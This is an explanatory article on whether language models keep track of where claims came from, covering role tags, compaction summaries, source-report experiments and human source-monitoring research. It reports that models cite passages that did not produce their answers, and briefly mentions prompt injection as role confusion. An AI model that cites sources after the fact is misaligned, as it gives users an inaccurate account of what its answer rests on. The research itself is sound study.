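# Can language models track whether a claim came from themselves, the user, or the world?

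## What it means to track the source of a claim

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to follow. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. During a conversation, the user states some claims, the model generates others, and more arrive in web pages, files and the results of tools such as search engines. The model has also learned many claims from its training texts. The source of a claim, or its provenance, is where it came from: the model itself, the user, or the world, meaning every other source.

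Claims should be treated differently depending on their source. A user is normally the authority on their own plans, a web page can be checked against other pages, and a model's guess should be treated as a guess until someone confirms it. People routinely sort their memories by source, an ability psychologists call source monitoring. It is less clear whether language models have a comparable ability, and users of deployed assistants have reported that models credited them with statements they never made.

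### One stream of tokens

Software splits a conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model as one sequence rather than as separate messages. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Developers train a model first on a huge body of text, then on text formatted as messages, with special tokens at the boundaries. These tokens, called role tags, label each stretch of text as system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the tags as the only structure in an otherwise continuous stream, and notes that they convey both who is speaking and how much authority the words carry.

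The tags are a convention that varies from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same base model. One model's format marks where each user message begins and ends but gives the replies no speaker label, while the other's labels every turn. Each model performs far worse with the other's tags. If the software leaves out the tag that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

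The harness, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools, adds the tags, and the model does not verify them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, states in its interface documentation that assistant messages are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". That presumption is false when a developer writes the start of a reply and lets the model continue from it. This technique, called prefilling, has ordinary uses such as forcing an answer into a particular format. Tags can also be coarse. In its guide *Handle tool calls*, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, instructs developers to return the result of a weather lookup inside a message whose role is "user", where only an inner block identifies the content as a tool result.

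Even an accurate tag identifies only the speaker, meaning whoever said the words. The speaker often differs from the claim's origin, which is where its content first came from. When a user pastes in a paragraph from a newspaper, the user is the speaker and the newspaper is the origin.

### Where a model can hold a claim

The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides memory in these systems into three stores: the weights, the context window and external memory. Another survey, *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), includes the same three in its classification. These stores differ a good deal in what they retain about sources.

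The weights are the numbers that training sets. They hold what the model learned from its training texts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and they persist from one conversation to the next. They have no separate field that records where each claim came from. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a third survey, describes this kind of memory as often less transparent than external records and harder to edit safely. Training may still leave some trace of a claim's source, but finding it takes experiments.

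The context window is the text the model can read while producing its next words. It preserves the exact wording, order and role tags while the text stays in it. While reading, the model also builds a key-value cache, a set of internal vectors for each token that the network's attention mechanism uses to process later tokens. The cache can hold information that the words alone don't. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same question produces different vectors depending on the document before it. The cache usually lasts for a single session.

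External memory is notes or records that software saves in one session and loads into the context window in another. Designers choose what to keep. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant that helps people recall past conversations, stores each memory with a time, a speaker label, the verbatim words, a summary and a pointer to the transcript. Other systems keep less. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing design, Mem0 loses a fact's source when it updates the fact and Memobase deletes the sources, but Supermemory keeps the passage each memory came from.

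*Memory in Large Language Models* observes that software has to paste a document retrieved from external memory into the prompt before the model can use it, and the document then becomes part of the context like everything else there. The same is true of a saved note. Whether the model can tell where the note came from then depends on the note's wording and any tag the harness gives it.

### A launch date, a venue and a price

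Suppose a user planning a product launch writes that it will take place on 14 May. The model suggests Riverside Hall as the venue without looking anything up. It then retrieves a web page that gives the ticket price as $40. At the end of the session, the model writes the summary "Launch on 14 May at Riverside Hall, tickets $40", and the harness saves it for a later session.

| Claim | Speaker at first mention | Speaker in the summary | Origin throughout |
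|---|---|---|---|
| The launch is on 14 May | User | Model | User |
| The venue is Riverside Hall | Model | Model | Model |
| Tickets cost $40 | Web page | Model | World (the web page) |

An assistant tag on the summary would be accurate, because the model wrote it, but it would be the same for all three claims. This does little harm during the first session, since the earlier turns are still in the context window and show who contributed what. In the later session only the summary remains. It states the venue, which nobody chose, in the same flat wording as the user's decision and the published price. A model that reads the summary has no textual reason to treat the venue differently, and might well send out invitations to Riverside Hall.

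Deployed software routinely does this kind of rewriting, called compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service that replaces the older turns of a conversation with a summary written by Claude, so that long tasks fit within the context window. The default instruction, as given in Anthropic's *Compaction* in May 2026, is to include "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no requirement to record who said what. Developers can replace that instruction with their own. UK AISI's *Compaction*, which documents software that the UK's AI Security Institute provides for testing models, lists a similar default: task overview, current state, discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. That software keeps the full history outside the model's input, where it is more useful to an auditor than to the model. Developers can sometimes choose the summary's speaker label too. TanStack's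 *Compaction*, a guide for web developers, describes a summary that enters as an assistant message unless the developer picks another role.

A summary can keep the origin of each claim. "The user set 14 May; I suggested Riverside Hall, not yet confirmed; the event page lists $40" is only slightly longer than a version without the origins. The benchmark *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) instructs the model that writes the memories to preserve the difference between what the user stated, what an assistant merely suggested and what a tool or third party reported, and never to record a suggestion as a user's decision unless the user endorsed it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) states the general principle that storing a model's inference does not entitle a system to present it as part of its real history with the user.

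### Four senses of "tracking"

The question of whether a model tracks sources can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The source of a claim is *recoverable* if the model's input contains enough information to work it out. This depends largely on the harness, which determines most of the input. In the example, all three origins are recoverable before the summary replaces the conversation, and none are afterwards. The source is *represented* if the model's internal activations differ according to where the claim came from. Researchers usually look for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. The source *affects behaviour* if the model acts differently because of it, for instance by asking the user to confirm Riverside Hall before booking it but accepting the date without checking. The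 source is *reportable* if the model's source report, its answer when asked where the claim came from, is correct.

These may not always match. The input may contain a role tag while the model's internal representation of the speaker depends on something else. Ye and colleagues found that it tends to follow the style of the text. A probe may detect a difference in the activations that doesn't affect what the model does next. A model might correctly say that a hall was its own suggestion and then book it anyway. It might also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Launch dates generally come from users, so a model could say "you told me" about one on that basis alone.

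Afendulev and colleagues provide a clear case in which recoverability and reporting diverge. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, let each model answer, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Between the answer and that last question, they edited the key-value cache. In one condition, the document stated that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one. The models still correctly reported the document as their source in every case, even though the cache no longer contained it.

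The opposite edit left the document unchanged and replaced the cached vectors for the question and answer with those from another run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report then matched the other run. The model would attribute "Paris" to its own knowledge even when its context still contained a document supporting that answer. The report therefore depended on a trace from the earlier computation, not on rereading the document.

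In the same study, the researchers found a direction in the cached vectors of the two smaller models that affected both source reports and behaviour. Pushing along it after the answer reversed between 98.9% and 100% of the models' source reports. A somewhat weaker push during the answer changed which source the model answered from in 51% to 85% of cases, even though the instructions favoured the other source. Reporting a source and answering from one thus shared some internal machinery, though the pushes changed reports more often than answers.

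These results don't show that source reports are generally accurate. The researchers kept only runs in which the model had first given the expected answer and the expected report, and they used a single wording of the source question. They also leave open whether the trace encodes that a supporting document was available or that the model relied on it.

### Truth, support and use

The Tokyo case also shows that the source of a claim is separate from its truth. The model was right about where its answer came from, but the answer was false. Similarly, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) observe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document is wrong. The user in the launch example may also have misremembered the date, and Riverside Hall may be an excellent choice.

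Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages relevant to a question and the model answers from them with citations. A cited passage can support an answer without having produced it, though readers will naturally assume the answer came from that passage. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. Most evaluations check the passage against the answer, which tests support but not causal influence.

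They tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that its developer trained for this kind of work. They took short phrases from the model's cited answers, appended them to other passages, and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously left uncited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control to measure how often the model cited the passage without the planted phrase. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was zero. With the phrase planted, the model cited the passage in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The gap between these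 rates and the earlier 57% is hard to interpret because the models differ and the original study counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared.

In one of their cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

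A citation that moves so easily is weak evidence of what produced the answer. But the test cannot establish what did produce it, and even when a citation stays in place, the model may have drawn the answer from its weights and attached the citation afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan also examined three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited much more faithfully, and the study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points.

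## How people judge the source of a memory, and how such judgements are scored

People, like language models, can name the right source of a claim by guessing well rather than by remembering. Psychologists have worked on this problem since around 1980. Their methods for separating memory from guessing need only a set of answers and a record of the true sources, so researchers can apply them to language models with few changes.

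### Memories without labels

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed the idea of reality monitoring to explain how people tell memories of their own thoughts and imaginings from memories of things they perceived, and why they sometimes confuse the two. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, placed reality monitoring within a wider framework that also covers telling one outside source from another. The framework is based on the idea that a memory normally contains no tag specifying its source, so people have to work out the source when they remember.

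People judge where a memory came from by its features. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry titled *Source Monitoring*, explain that memories of perceived events usually contain more detail about sights, places and times, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of mental work, such as the effort of forming an image. A memory with a lot of visual detail therefore tends to seem like something the person saw. Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, give the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so concludes that it came from the radio rather than television.

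These differences hold only on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so a person can be wrong about a source even when their memory is working normally. In this framework, the same process produces both correct and mistaken attributions. Most attributions are quick, but people sometimes reason more slowly, as when someone vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people do more of this checking when a mistake would have serious consequences.

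If people judge a memory's source by its features, they should confuse sources more often when the features are alike. Finke, Johnson and Shyi (1988) describe an experiment in which people heard another person say some words and imagined others. They had more difficulty telling the two apart if they had imagined the words in the other person's voice rather than their own. Effort should reduce confusion, since an image that takes some reflection to form should be easier to recognise later as one's own.

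On this account, human memory has no label like a role tag. Ye and colleagues found that models rely on style, which is closer to how people judge the source of a memory.

Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017), in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, distinguish three kinds of source monitoring by which sources a person has to tell apart. External source monitoring means telling apart two outside sources, such as two people who might have told you something. Internal source monitoring means telling apart two things you did yourself, such as saying a sentence aloud and only thinking it. Reality monitoring means telling apart what came from you and what came from an outside source. In the launch example, deciding whether the ticket price came from the user or a web page is external source monitoring, and deciding whether Riverside Hall was the model's idea or the user's is reality monitoring.

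### Experiments with words and gestures

Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, compared two of these kinds. College students met in small groups, where two of them took turns saying single words while the others listened. The speakers were later better than the listeners at identifying who had said each word, both when they had chosen their words fairly freely and when specific cues had constrained them. Speakers had to distinguish their own words from another person's, while listeners had to distinguish between two other people. The result fits the idea that self-generated memories differ in kind from perceived ones, though speakers may also have paid closer attention because they had to take part.

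Many later experiments use familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants see or hear either the whole pair or only its beginning, and then have to imagine the missing word. The word is "Hardy" in both cases, so its content gives no clue about whether it was perceived or imagined. At test, participants get the first word and say whether its partner was perceived, imagined or new.

Garrison, Bond and colleagues ran this test on 45 people, in eight blocks that each had 24 pairs to study and 12 new ones at test. They also varied whether participants read or heard the pairs, and whether they then said the complete pair aloud or silently. The recognition score was the proportion of old items correctly called old minus the proportion of new items wrongly called old. It was 89.8% for pairs that participants had completed themselves and 82.8% for pairs presented whole. Psychologists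 call this advantage for self-produced material the generation effect. Speaking aloud also helped, with a score of 89.4% against 83.2% for silent speech.

People can recognise a pair without knowing where its second word came from, and the researchers scored source judgements only for pairs that participants had recognised. Participants judged the source more accurately after speaking aloud than after speaking silently. They did worse overall when they had heard the pairs than when they had read them. The researchers had predicted this, since a word you say in your head is more like a word you hear than a word on a screen.

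Participants more often mistook a word they had supplied for one they had perceived than the reverse, which psychologists call an externalising bias. People also tend to attribute items they have never encountered before to someone else. One explanation, which Johnson and Raye named the "it had to be you" effect, is that people believe they would remember having thought of something themselves, so when they don't, they credit another person. This rule is reasonable, but it produces an answer even when people have no memory of the source.

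The same bias appeared when participants judged who had spoken. In the first experiment by Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, either the participant or the experimenter read each pair aloud. The researchers had chosen the 47 participants for high or low scores on a questionnaire about hearing voices, but the two groups performed about equally well. Participants correctly attributed 96% of the recognised pairs that the experimenter had read, but only 88% to 90% of those they had read themselves.

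People do not always tend to attribute their memories to an outside source, however. In *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017) had participants take turns forming letters and other shapes with their bodies, alongside a partner who was in fact a member of the research team. The next day, one group had to repeat their own actions and another had to repeat the partner's. The first group produced an average of 23.8 of their own actions and, by mistake, 8.3 of the partner's. The second produced 15.9 of the partner's actions and, by mistake, 7.7 of their own. Mistakes in the two directions made up a similar share of what people recalled, between a fifth and a quarter. In this recall task, participants produced actions instead of judging ones shown to them, so they could also have invented an action that happened to match one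 from the day before.

With spoken pairs, participants got the experimenter's words right more often than their own. They may have remembered the experimenter's words better, but they could equally have said "experimenter" whenever they were unsure.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose a judge reads a list of claims, some of them the judge's own and some the user's, and labels each one "self" or "user". The hit rate, H, is the share of the judge's own claims that the judge labels "self". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of the user's claims that the judge also labels "self". Signal detection theory treats each claim as producing some amount of evidence for "self". The amounts for the two sources follow two bell curves of equal width, and the judge answers "self" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Two numbers then describe the judge:

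d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves and is zero for a judge who cannot tell the sources apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means the judge says "self" on relatively weak evidence.

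A judge with H = 0.80 and F = 0.40 correctly attributes 80% of their own claims and 60% of the user's, so they seem to remember their own better. The two z values are about 0.84 and −0.25, which give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about −0.29. A second judge, with H = 0.60 and F = 0.20, correctly attributes 60% of their own claims and 80% of the user's. Their d′ is the same, but their c is about +0.29. The two judges separate the sources equally well and differ only in which answer they favour. An unbiased judge with the same d′ would be right about 71% of the time on each source.

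In the extreme case, a judge who says "self" every time is right about all of their own claims with a d′ of zero. An assistant that answered "you told me that" to every question about sources would likewise get a perfect score on any test made up only of things the user had said. (A hit rate of exactly 1 or a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 would make z infinite, so researchers adjust such values slightly before computing d′.)

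Of the spoken word pairs they recognised, participants said "self" for about 89% of those they had spoken and 4% of those the experimenter had spoken. These averages give a d′ of about 3.0 and a c of about +0.26, which means participants were very good at telling the speakers apart and leaned towards saying "experimenter". Signal detection theory uses a single sensitivity for both sources, so it attributes the whole difference in accuracy between the experimenter's pairs (96%) and the participants' own (89%) to this bias.

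In their second experiment, Garrison, Moseley and colleagues used signal detection measures, which separate sensitivity from bias in a way that raw accuracy cannot. They had 124 people say word pairs either aloud or silently, and after a 15-minute break asked which they had done for each pair. Average sensitivity was 1.68 when participants had supplied the second word and 1.04 when they had only read it. For bias the researchers used an older measure, β, which is 1 for an unbiased judge, and found no significant difference between the two conditions. Supplying a word therefore made people better at remembering how they had said it, without a detectable change in which answer they preferred.

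### Separating memory from guessing

Most source tests include new items and allow a third answer, "new", so a person can name the right source in several ways. They may recognise an item and remember its source, recognise it and guess the source, or fail to recognise it, guess that it is old, and then guess the source.

Batchelder and Riefer (1990), in *Multinomial Processing Models of Source Monitoring*, introduced a family of statistical models that give each of these steps a probability. Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder published a widely used version in 1996, the two-high-threshold model. In a simplified form it has four quantities:

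- D is the probability of recognising an old item as old, or a new item as new.
- d is the probability of remembering the source of an item that one has recognised.
- b is the probability of guessing "old" when recognition fails.
- g is the probability of guessing "self" when one doesn't remember the source.

The name refers to the assumption that memory either delivers a correct answer or delivers nothing. There is one threshold for detecting old items and another for detecting new ones, and all mistakes come from guessing. The probability of answering "self" to an item that did come from oneself is the sum of the three routes to that answer:

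P("self" | self) = Dd + D(1 − d)g + (1 − D)bg

For an item that came from the user, the probability of a correct answer has the same form, with 1 − g in place of g:

P("user" | user) = Dd + D(1 − d)(1 − g) + (1 − D)b(1 − g)

Suppose a person recognises 80% of items (D = 0.8) and remembers the source of half of those (d = 0.5). They guess that half of the unrecognised items appeared earlier (b = 0.5), and when unsure of the source they guess "self" 30% of the time (g = 0.3) and "user" 70% of the time. The three routes to a correct answer contribute 0.40, 0.12 and 0.03 for their own items, so they attribute 55% of these correctly. For the user's items the routes contribute 0.40, 0.28 and 0.07, or 75%. The gap of 20 percentage points comes entirely from guessing, because the person remembers the source of half the items they recognise in both cases.

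| True source | Answers "self" | Answers "user" | Answers "new" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| User | 15% | 75% | 10% |
| New item | 3% | 7% | 90% |

A researcher sees only a table like this one and has to estimate D, d, b and g from it. Nobody can remember the source of an item they have never encountered, so any source given for a new item is a guess. This person wrongly calls 10% of the new items old and assigns three in ten of those to themselves, so g is 0.3. Subtracting the share of old items called "new" (10%) from the share of new items called "new" (90%) gives D = 0.8. In the "self" column, subtracting 15% from 55% removes the guesses and leaves Dd = 0.40, so d is 0.5. The person calls half of the 20% of items they fail to recognise "new", so b is 0.5.

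Simpler corrections solve only part of the problem. The HED Task Catalog's *Source Memory Task*, a reference entry for experimenters, gives the main measure as the proportion of recognised items whose source the participant correctly names. In the example, dividing by the 90% of old items that the person calls old gives 61% for their own items and 83% for the user's, so the gap remains. Averaging the two gives 72% and removes the effect of g, but the average still depends on how well the person recognises items. If D fell to 0.4 and nothing else changed, the average would drop to 64%, even though the person would still remember the source of half the items they recognised.

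Response biases can alter the conclusions of experiments. In *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring*, Riefer, Hu and Batchelder argue that several such biases can combine to confound source-monitoring data, including in studies of the generation effect. If people attribute unfamiliar items to others, their accuracy on their own items reflects that habit as well as their memory. To address this, the researchers used a model that estimates memory and bias separately, and applied it to two new experiments.

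Psychologists have disagreed about whether memory for sources is all-or-nothing. Threshold models and signal detection theory can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a judge recognises every item and has only two answers to choose from, with H = 0.80 and F = 0.40 as before. A threshold model gives d = 0.40 (the difference between H and F) and g = 0.67, while signal detection theory gives d′ = 1.1 and c = −0.29. The predictions differ when the judge becomes more willing to say "self". If H rises to 0.98, the threshold model keeps the difference at 0.40 and so predicts F = 0.58, while signal detection theory predicts F of about 0.83. An experimenter can therefore compare the theories by changing the judge's bias, for instance by rewarding one answer more than the other.

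Kinchla objected to the threshold assumptions in Batchelder and Riefer's model and preferred signal detection theory. *Measuring Memory Factors in Source Monitoring*, a reply to Kinchla, pointed out that most of his criticisms relied on data from simple yes-or-no recognition, and that source monitoring is more complicated. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* later reported five experiments that manipulated response bias in different ways, and concluded that the two approaches are at least equally valid as measurement tools. So when scoring a test, using either approach instead of raw accuracy probably matters more than which one is used.

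The two-high-threshold model also assumes that people can remember a source only for items they have recognised. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, note that researchers still debate this assumption. They review experiments that made people answer after set intervals, which mostly suggest that people can recognise an item before they can name its source. In their experiment, participants answered the source question either straight after recognising each item or in a later block. The estimated speed of the memory processes did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, so they found no sign that people begin retrieving the source while still deciding whether an item is old.

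### Remembering what an AI wrote

Two recent studies have applied these methods to text from language models. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, tested whether people notice and remember that something they read came from an AI. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three of the sites had AI-written content and three had human-written content, but the researchers did not point this out. Participants then took an unannounced test with the 84 statements and 42 new ones. For each one, they named the website where they had seen it or answered "new".

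Participants recognised the statements well (D = 0.79). When they had forgotten the particular website, the probability that they still remembered what kind of site it was was 0.00 for AI sites and 0.12 for human ones. Under the model's equations, these estimates imply that participants who called a statement old named the right kind of site about 51% of the time for AI sites and 56% for human ones. Guessing alone would achieve almost all of that accuracy. Participants also barely remembered the individual websites, so they may never have paid attention to the sources. The experiment shows that people don't spontaneously store the distinction when nobody draws attention to it, but it doesn't show how well they would do if they tried.

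Reading websites involves only outside sources. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested people who had worked with an AI themselves, which makes the task closer to reality monitoring. The 184 participants each came up with 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, then expanded each idea into a sentence. They did half of each step alone and half with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. When working with the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting. About a week later, they saw the 40 sentences again, along with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and then did the same for the wording.

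| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that using AI impairs memory for sources, most of all when a person and an AI divide the work. The accuracy of 37.7% suggests that something besides forgetting is involved, since someone who had forgotten an idea's source and guessed at random would be right half the time. Participants did worse because they relied on a misleading cue. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and if the sentence was in their own words, they tended to assume the idea was theirs too. More than half said that writing style had helped them decide. The wording was a poor guide to the idea's source because the experimenters had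 independently varied who supplied the idea and who wrote the sentence.

The effect of the cue is clearer if we treat "my own idea" as the target answer and compute d′ and c from these averages. For sentences that participants had written alone, H is 0.924 and F is 0.623, so d′ is about 1.1 and c is about −0.87. For sentences written with AI, H is 0.640 and F is 0.207, so d′ is about 1.2 and c is about +0.23. Participants were thus about equally able to tell their own ideas from the chatbot's in both cases, but their bias shifted from a strong preference for "mine" to a mild preference for "AI". The same calculation for the source of the sentences gives a d′ of 2.2 when the idea was their own and 2.0 when it came with AI support. These estimates are rough because they use group averages, but they suggest that much of the apparent memory loss in mixed work is a shift in how people guess.

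Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a threshold model, separately for ideas and sentences. They estimated that participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When participants didn't remember, they guessed "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. Because the model uses a single guessing rate for all ideas, it implies that participants would be right about roughly 65% of the ideas that came with AI support, whoever wrote the sentence. Their actual accuracy was 37.7% or 79.3%, depending on who wrote the sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't capture how answers depend on the individual item, and advise reading its estimates as averages. Such a model corrects for a general preference for one answer, but not for a preference that changes with the style of the text being judged.

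Participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. For ideas that the chatbot supplied and they wrote up themselves, they were wrong more often than right. Their confidence in these answers still averaged 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and how confident they were in an answer had almost no relation to whether it was correct.

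## When people take others' ideas for their own, or imagined events for real ones

What people do with an idea after first encountering it can change where they later think it came from. In cryptomnesia, a person remembers someone else's idea but mistakes it for a new one of their own. In imagination inflation, imagining an event makes a person more confident that it happened. Chat assistants often rework their users' ideas and reason about hypothetical situations, so they have many opportunities to make similar mistakes.

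### Unconscious plagiarism in the laboratory

The psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on cryptomnesia in 1989. Students in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as sports. Each student then tried to recall only their own examples. Finally, they had to produce examples that nobody in the group had mentioned.

Students copied one another at all three stages, in 3% to 9% of cases according to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018). The rate was highest in the final stage, at 9%, according to Elliman's *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (2009), a student project at the University of Plymouth. Elliman notes that the copying exceeded chance at every stage. Some overlap would occur even if students remembered none of the earlier answers, since a student asked for another sport might think of tennis independently. Elliman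 also notes that students repeated other people's examples more often than their own.

These rates are low per answer, but most people copied something. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes a summary by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg, who reports that 75% of participants copied at least once when recalling their own examples and 70% when producing new ones. This is consistent with the low rates per answer, since someone who gives 16 answers with an 8% chance of copying each time has about a three in four chance of copying at least once.

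Part of this copying may have been guesswork, because Brown and Murphy required participants to recall as many examples as they had originally given. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that people may have filled the gaps with answers they doubted, or even knew to be someone else's. Their own participants were free to leave gaps and still made mistakes about sources. *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism* describes simulations of participants who guessed whatever came easily to mind. Guessing alone could not reproduce the pattern of people's answers.

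The rate also depends on the task. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), participants took turns with a computer partner to find words in puzzles, and copied substantially more than Brown and Murphy's students had. Elliman describes four experiments from 1997 in which Marsh, Landau and Hicks found that people solving problems made more source errors than people whose main job was to judge sources. The problem solvers copied less when told to monitor their sources carefully, and more when short of time. People may therefore have information about a source that they don't use unless someone asks for it.

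### Improving an idea and merely imagining it

Outside the laboratory, people usually think about an idea before they claim it. To study this, Stark, Perfect and Newstead added a stage to Brown and Murphy's procedure in *When elaboration leads to appropriation* (2005). Groups of four thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. They then suggested improvements to a quarter of the ideas, imagined and rated a quarter, listened to a quarter again, and did nothing more with the rest. Participants later claimed more of other people's ideas as their own if they had suggested improvements to them. Imagining the ideas had no such effect. Elliman reports that in a version of the experiment that offered money for avoiding plagiarism, 75% of participants still claimed at least one idea that wasn't theirs, and nobody earned the reward.

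Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, tested whether ideas that people have improved feel like their own because they adapted them to their own lives. For instance, someone asked to improve the idea of using a brick as a doorstop might picture it painted to match their own hallway. Participants improved some ideas to suit themselves and others to suit a person over 65, writing three improvements for each idea. A week later, they tried to recall the ideas they had originally contributed. Twenty-seven people completed the first experiment, which used everyday objects. The second had 29 participants and asked for ways to improve university and city life. The table shows what share of the ideas participants recalled as their own were someone else's.

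| What participants had done with the ideas | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined them | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved them for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved them for an older person's use | 36.2% | 41.1% |

Improving an idea for a stranger's benefit had the same effect as improving it for oneself, so personal relevance cannot explain it. The percentages are high partly because people recalled few ideas. In the first experiment, each row covers 4 of the participant's own ideas and 12 from the rest of the group. On average, participants claimed as their own 1.37 of the 12 ideas they had improved for themselves (about 11%) and 0.26 of the 12 they had left alone (about 2%). By this measure, improving ideas multiplied the errors by five rather than two.

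Perfect and Stark explain the effect by what each activity leaves in memory. Suggesting an improvement to an idea requires generating something, as coming up with the idea does. A person who later remembers that mental effort may take it as a sign that the idea was theirs. Imagining an idea leaves a mental picture, which is easier to tell apart from the experience of inventing it.

Several other results support this explanation. Imagining and improving helped people recall their own ideas about equally well, so a stronger memory is not enough to make someone else's idea seem like one's own. Neither activity increased copying when participants had to produce new ideas, probably because both made the old ones easier to recognise as old. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants imagined ideas that someone else had already improved. They claimed these no more often than untouched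 ideas, even though the ideas were as detailed as ones they might have improved themselves. In another of the researchers' studies, the number of times participants improved an idea predicted whether they later claimed it, but arbitrary quality ratings given to the ideas did not. Elliman expected participants to claim more of their partner's ideas after hearing themselves read them aloud, but only improving the ideas significantly increased these claims.

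People also mistakenly credit others with their own ideas, but experiments that ask only for a person's own ideas cannot detect this. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people name members of categories, then asked half of the participants to recall their own answers and the other half to recall their partner's. Both after a day and after a week, those recalling their partner's answers included about twice as many from the wrong source as those recalling their own. Participants remembered their own answers better, so they had more of them available to misattribute.

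In a follow-up, 19 participants sorted everything they could recall into two columns, one for each partner. After a day, they credited 6.3% of their own recalled answers to their partner and claimed 9.4% of their partner's as their own. After a week, the figures were 17.2% and 22.1%. The difference between the two kinds of error was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones, which Hollins and colleagues review, suggests that improving ideas can reverse the usual pattern. Participants gave away their own ideas more often than they claimed someone else's when the ideas had not been improved, but the reverse was true for improved ideas.

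### Growing surer of an imagined childhood event

In 1996 Maryanne Garry, Charles Manning, Elizabeth Loftus and Steven Sherman introduced the standard test of imagination inflation. They gave 38 college students a list of 40 childhood events, such as breaking a window with a hand. The students rated each event from 1 (definitely did not happen to me) to 8 (definitely happened to me). Two weeks later, they imagined four of eight target events that had received low ratings, and the other four served as controls. The researchers then pretended to have lost the original forms and asked the students to fill in new ones.

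Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, report that among events initially rated 1 to 4, ratings rose for 34% of the imagined events and 25% of the control events. Ratings rose to 8 for 6 of 112 imagined events and 2 of 119 control events.

The rise among the controls may reflect regression to the mean, a problem that Garry and her co-authors raised themselves and that Pezdek and Eddy later pressed. Any rating contains some random error, and an event with a very low rating is more likely than average to have been rated too low. Its second rating will therefore tend to be higher even if nothing has happened in between. Pezdek and Eddy tested 43 students and 32 older adults. Confidence rose for events that participants had first considered unlikely and fell for those they had considered likely, as regression predicts. Among the unlikely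 events, ratings rose by 1.13 points for imagined events and 0.68 for controls, but the effect of imagining was not significant.

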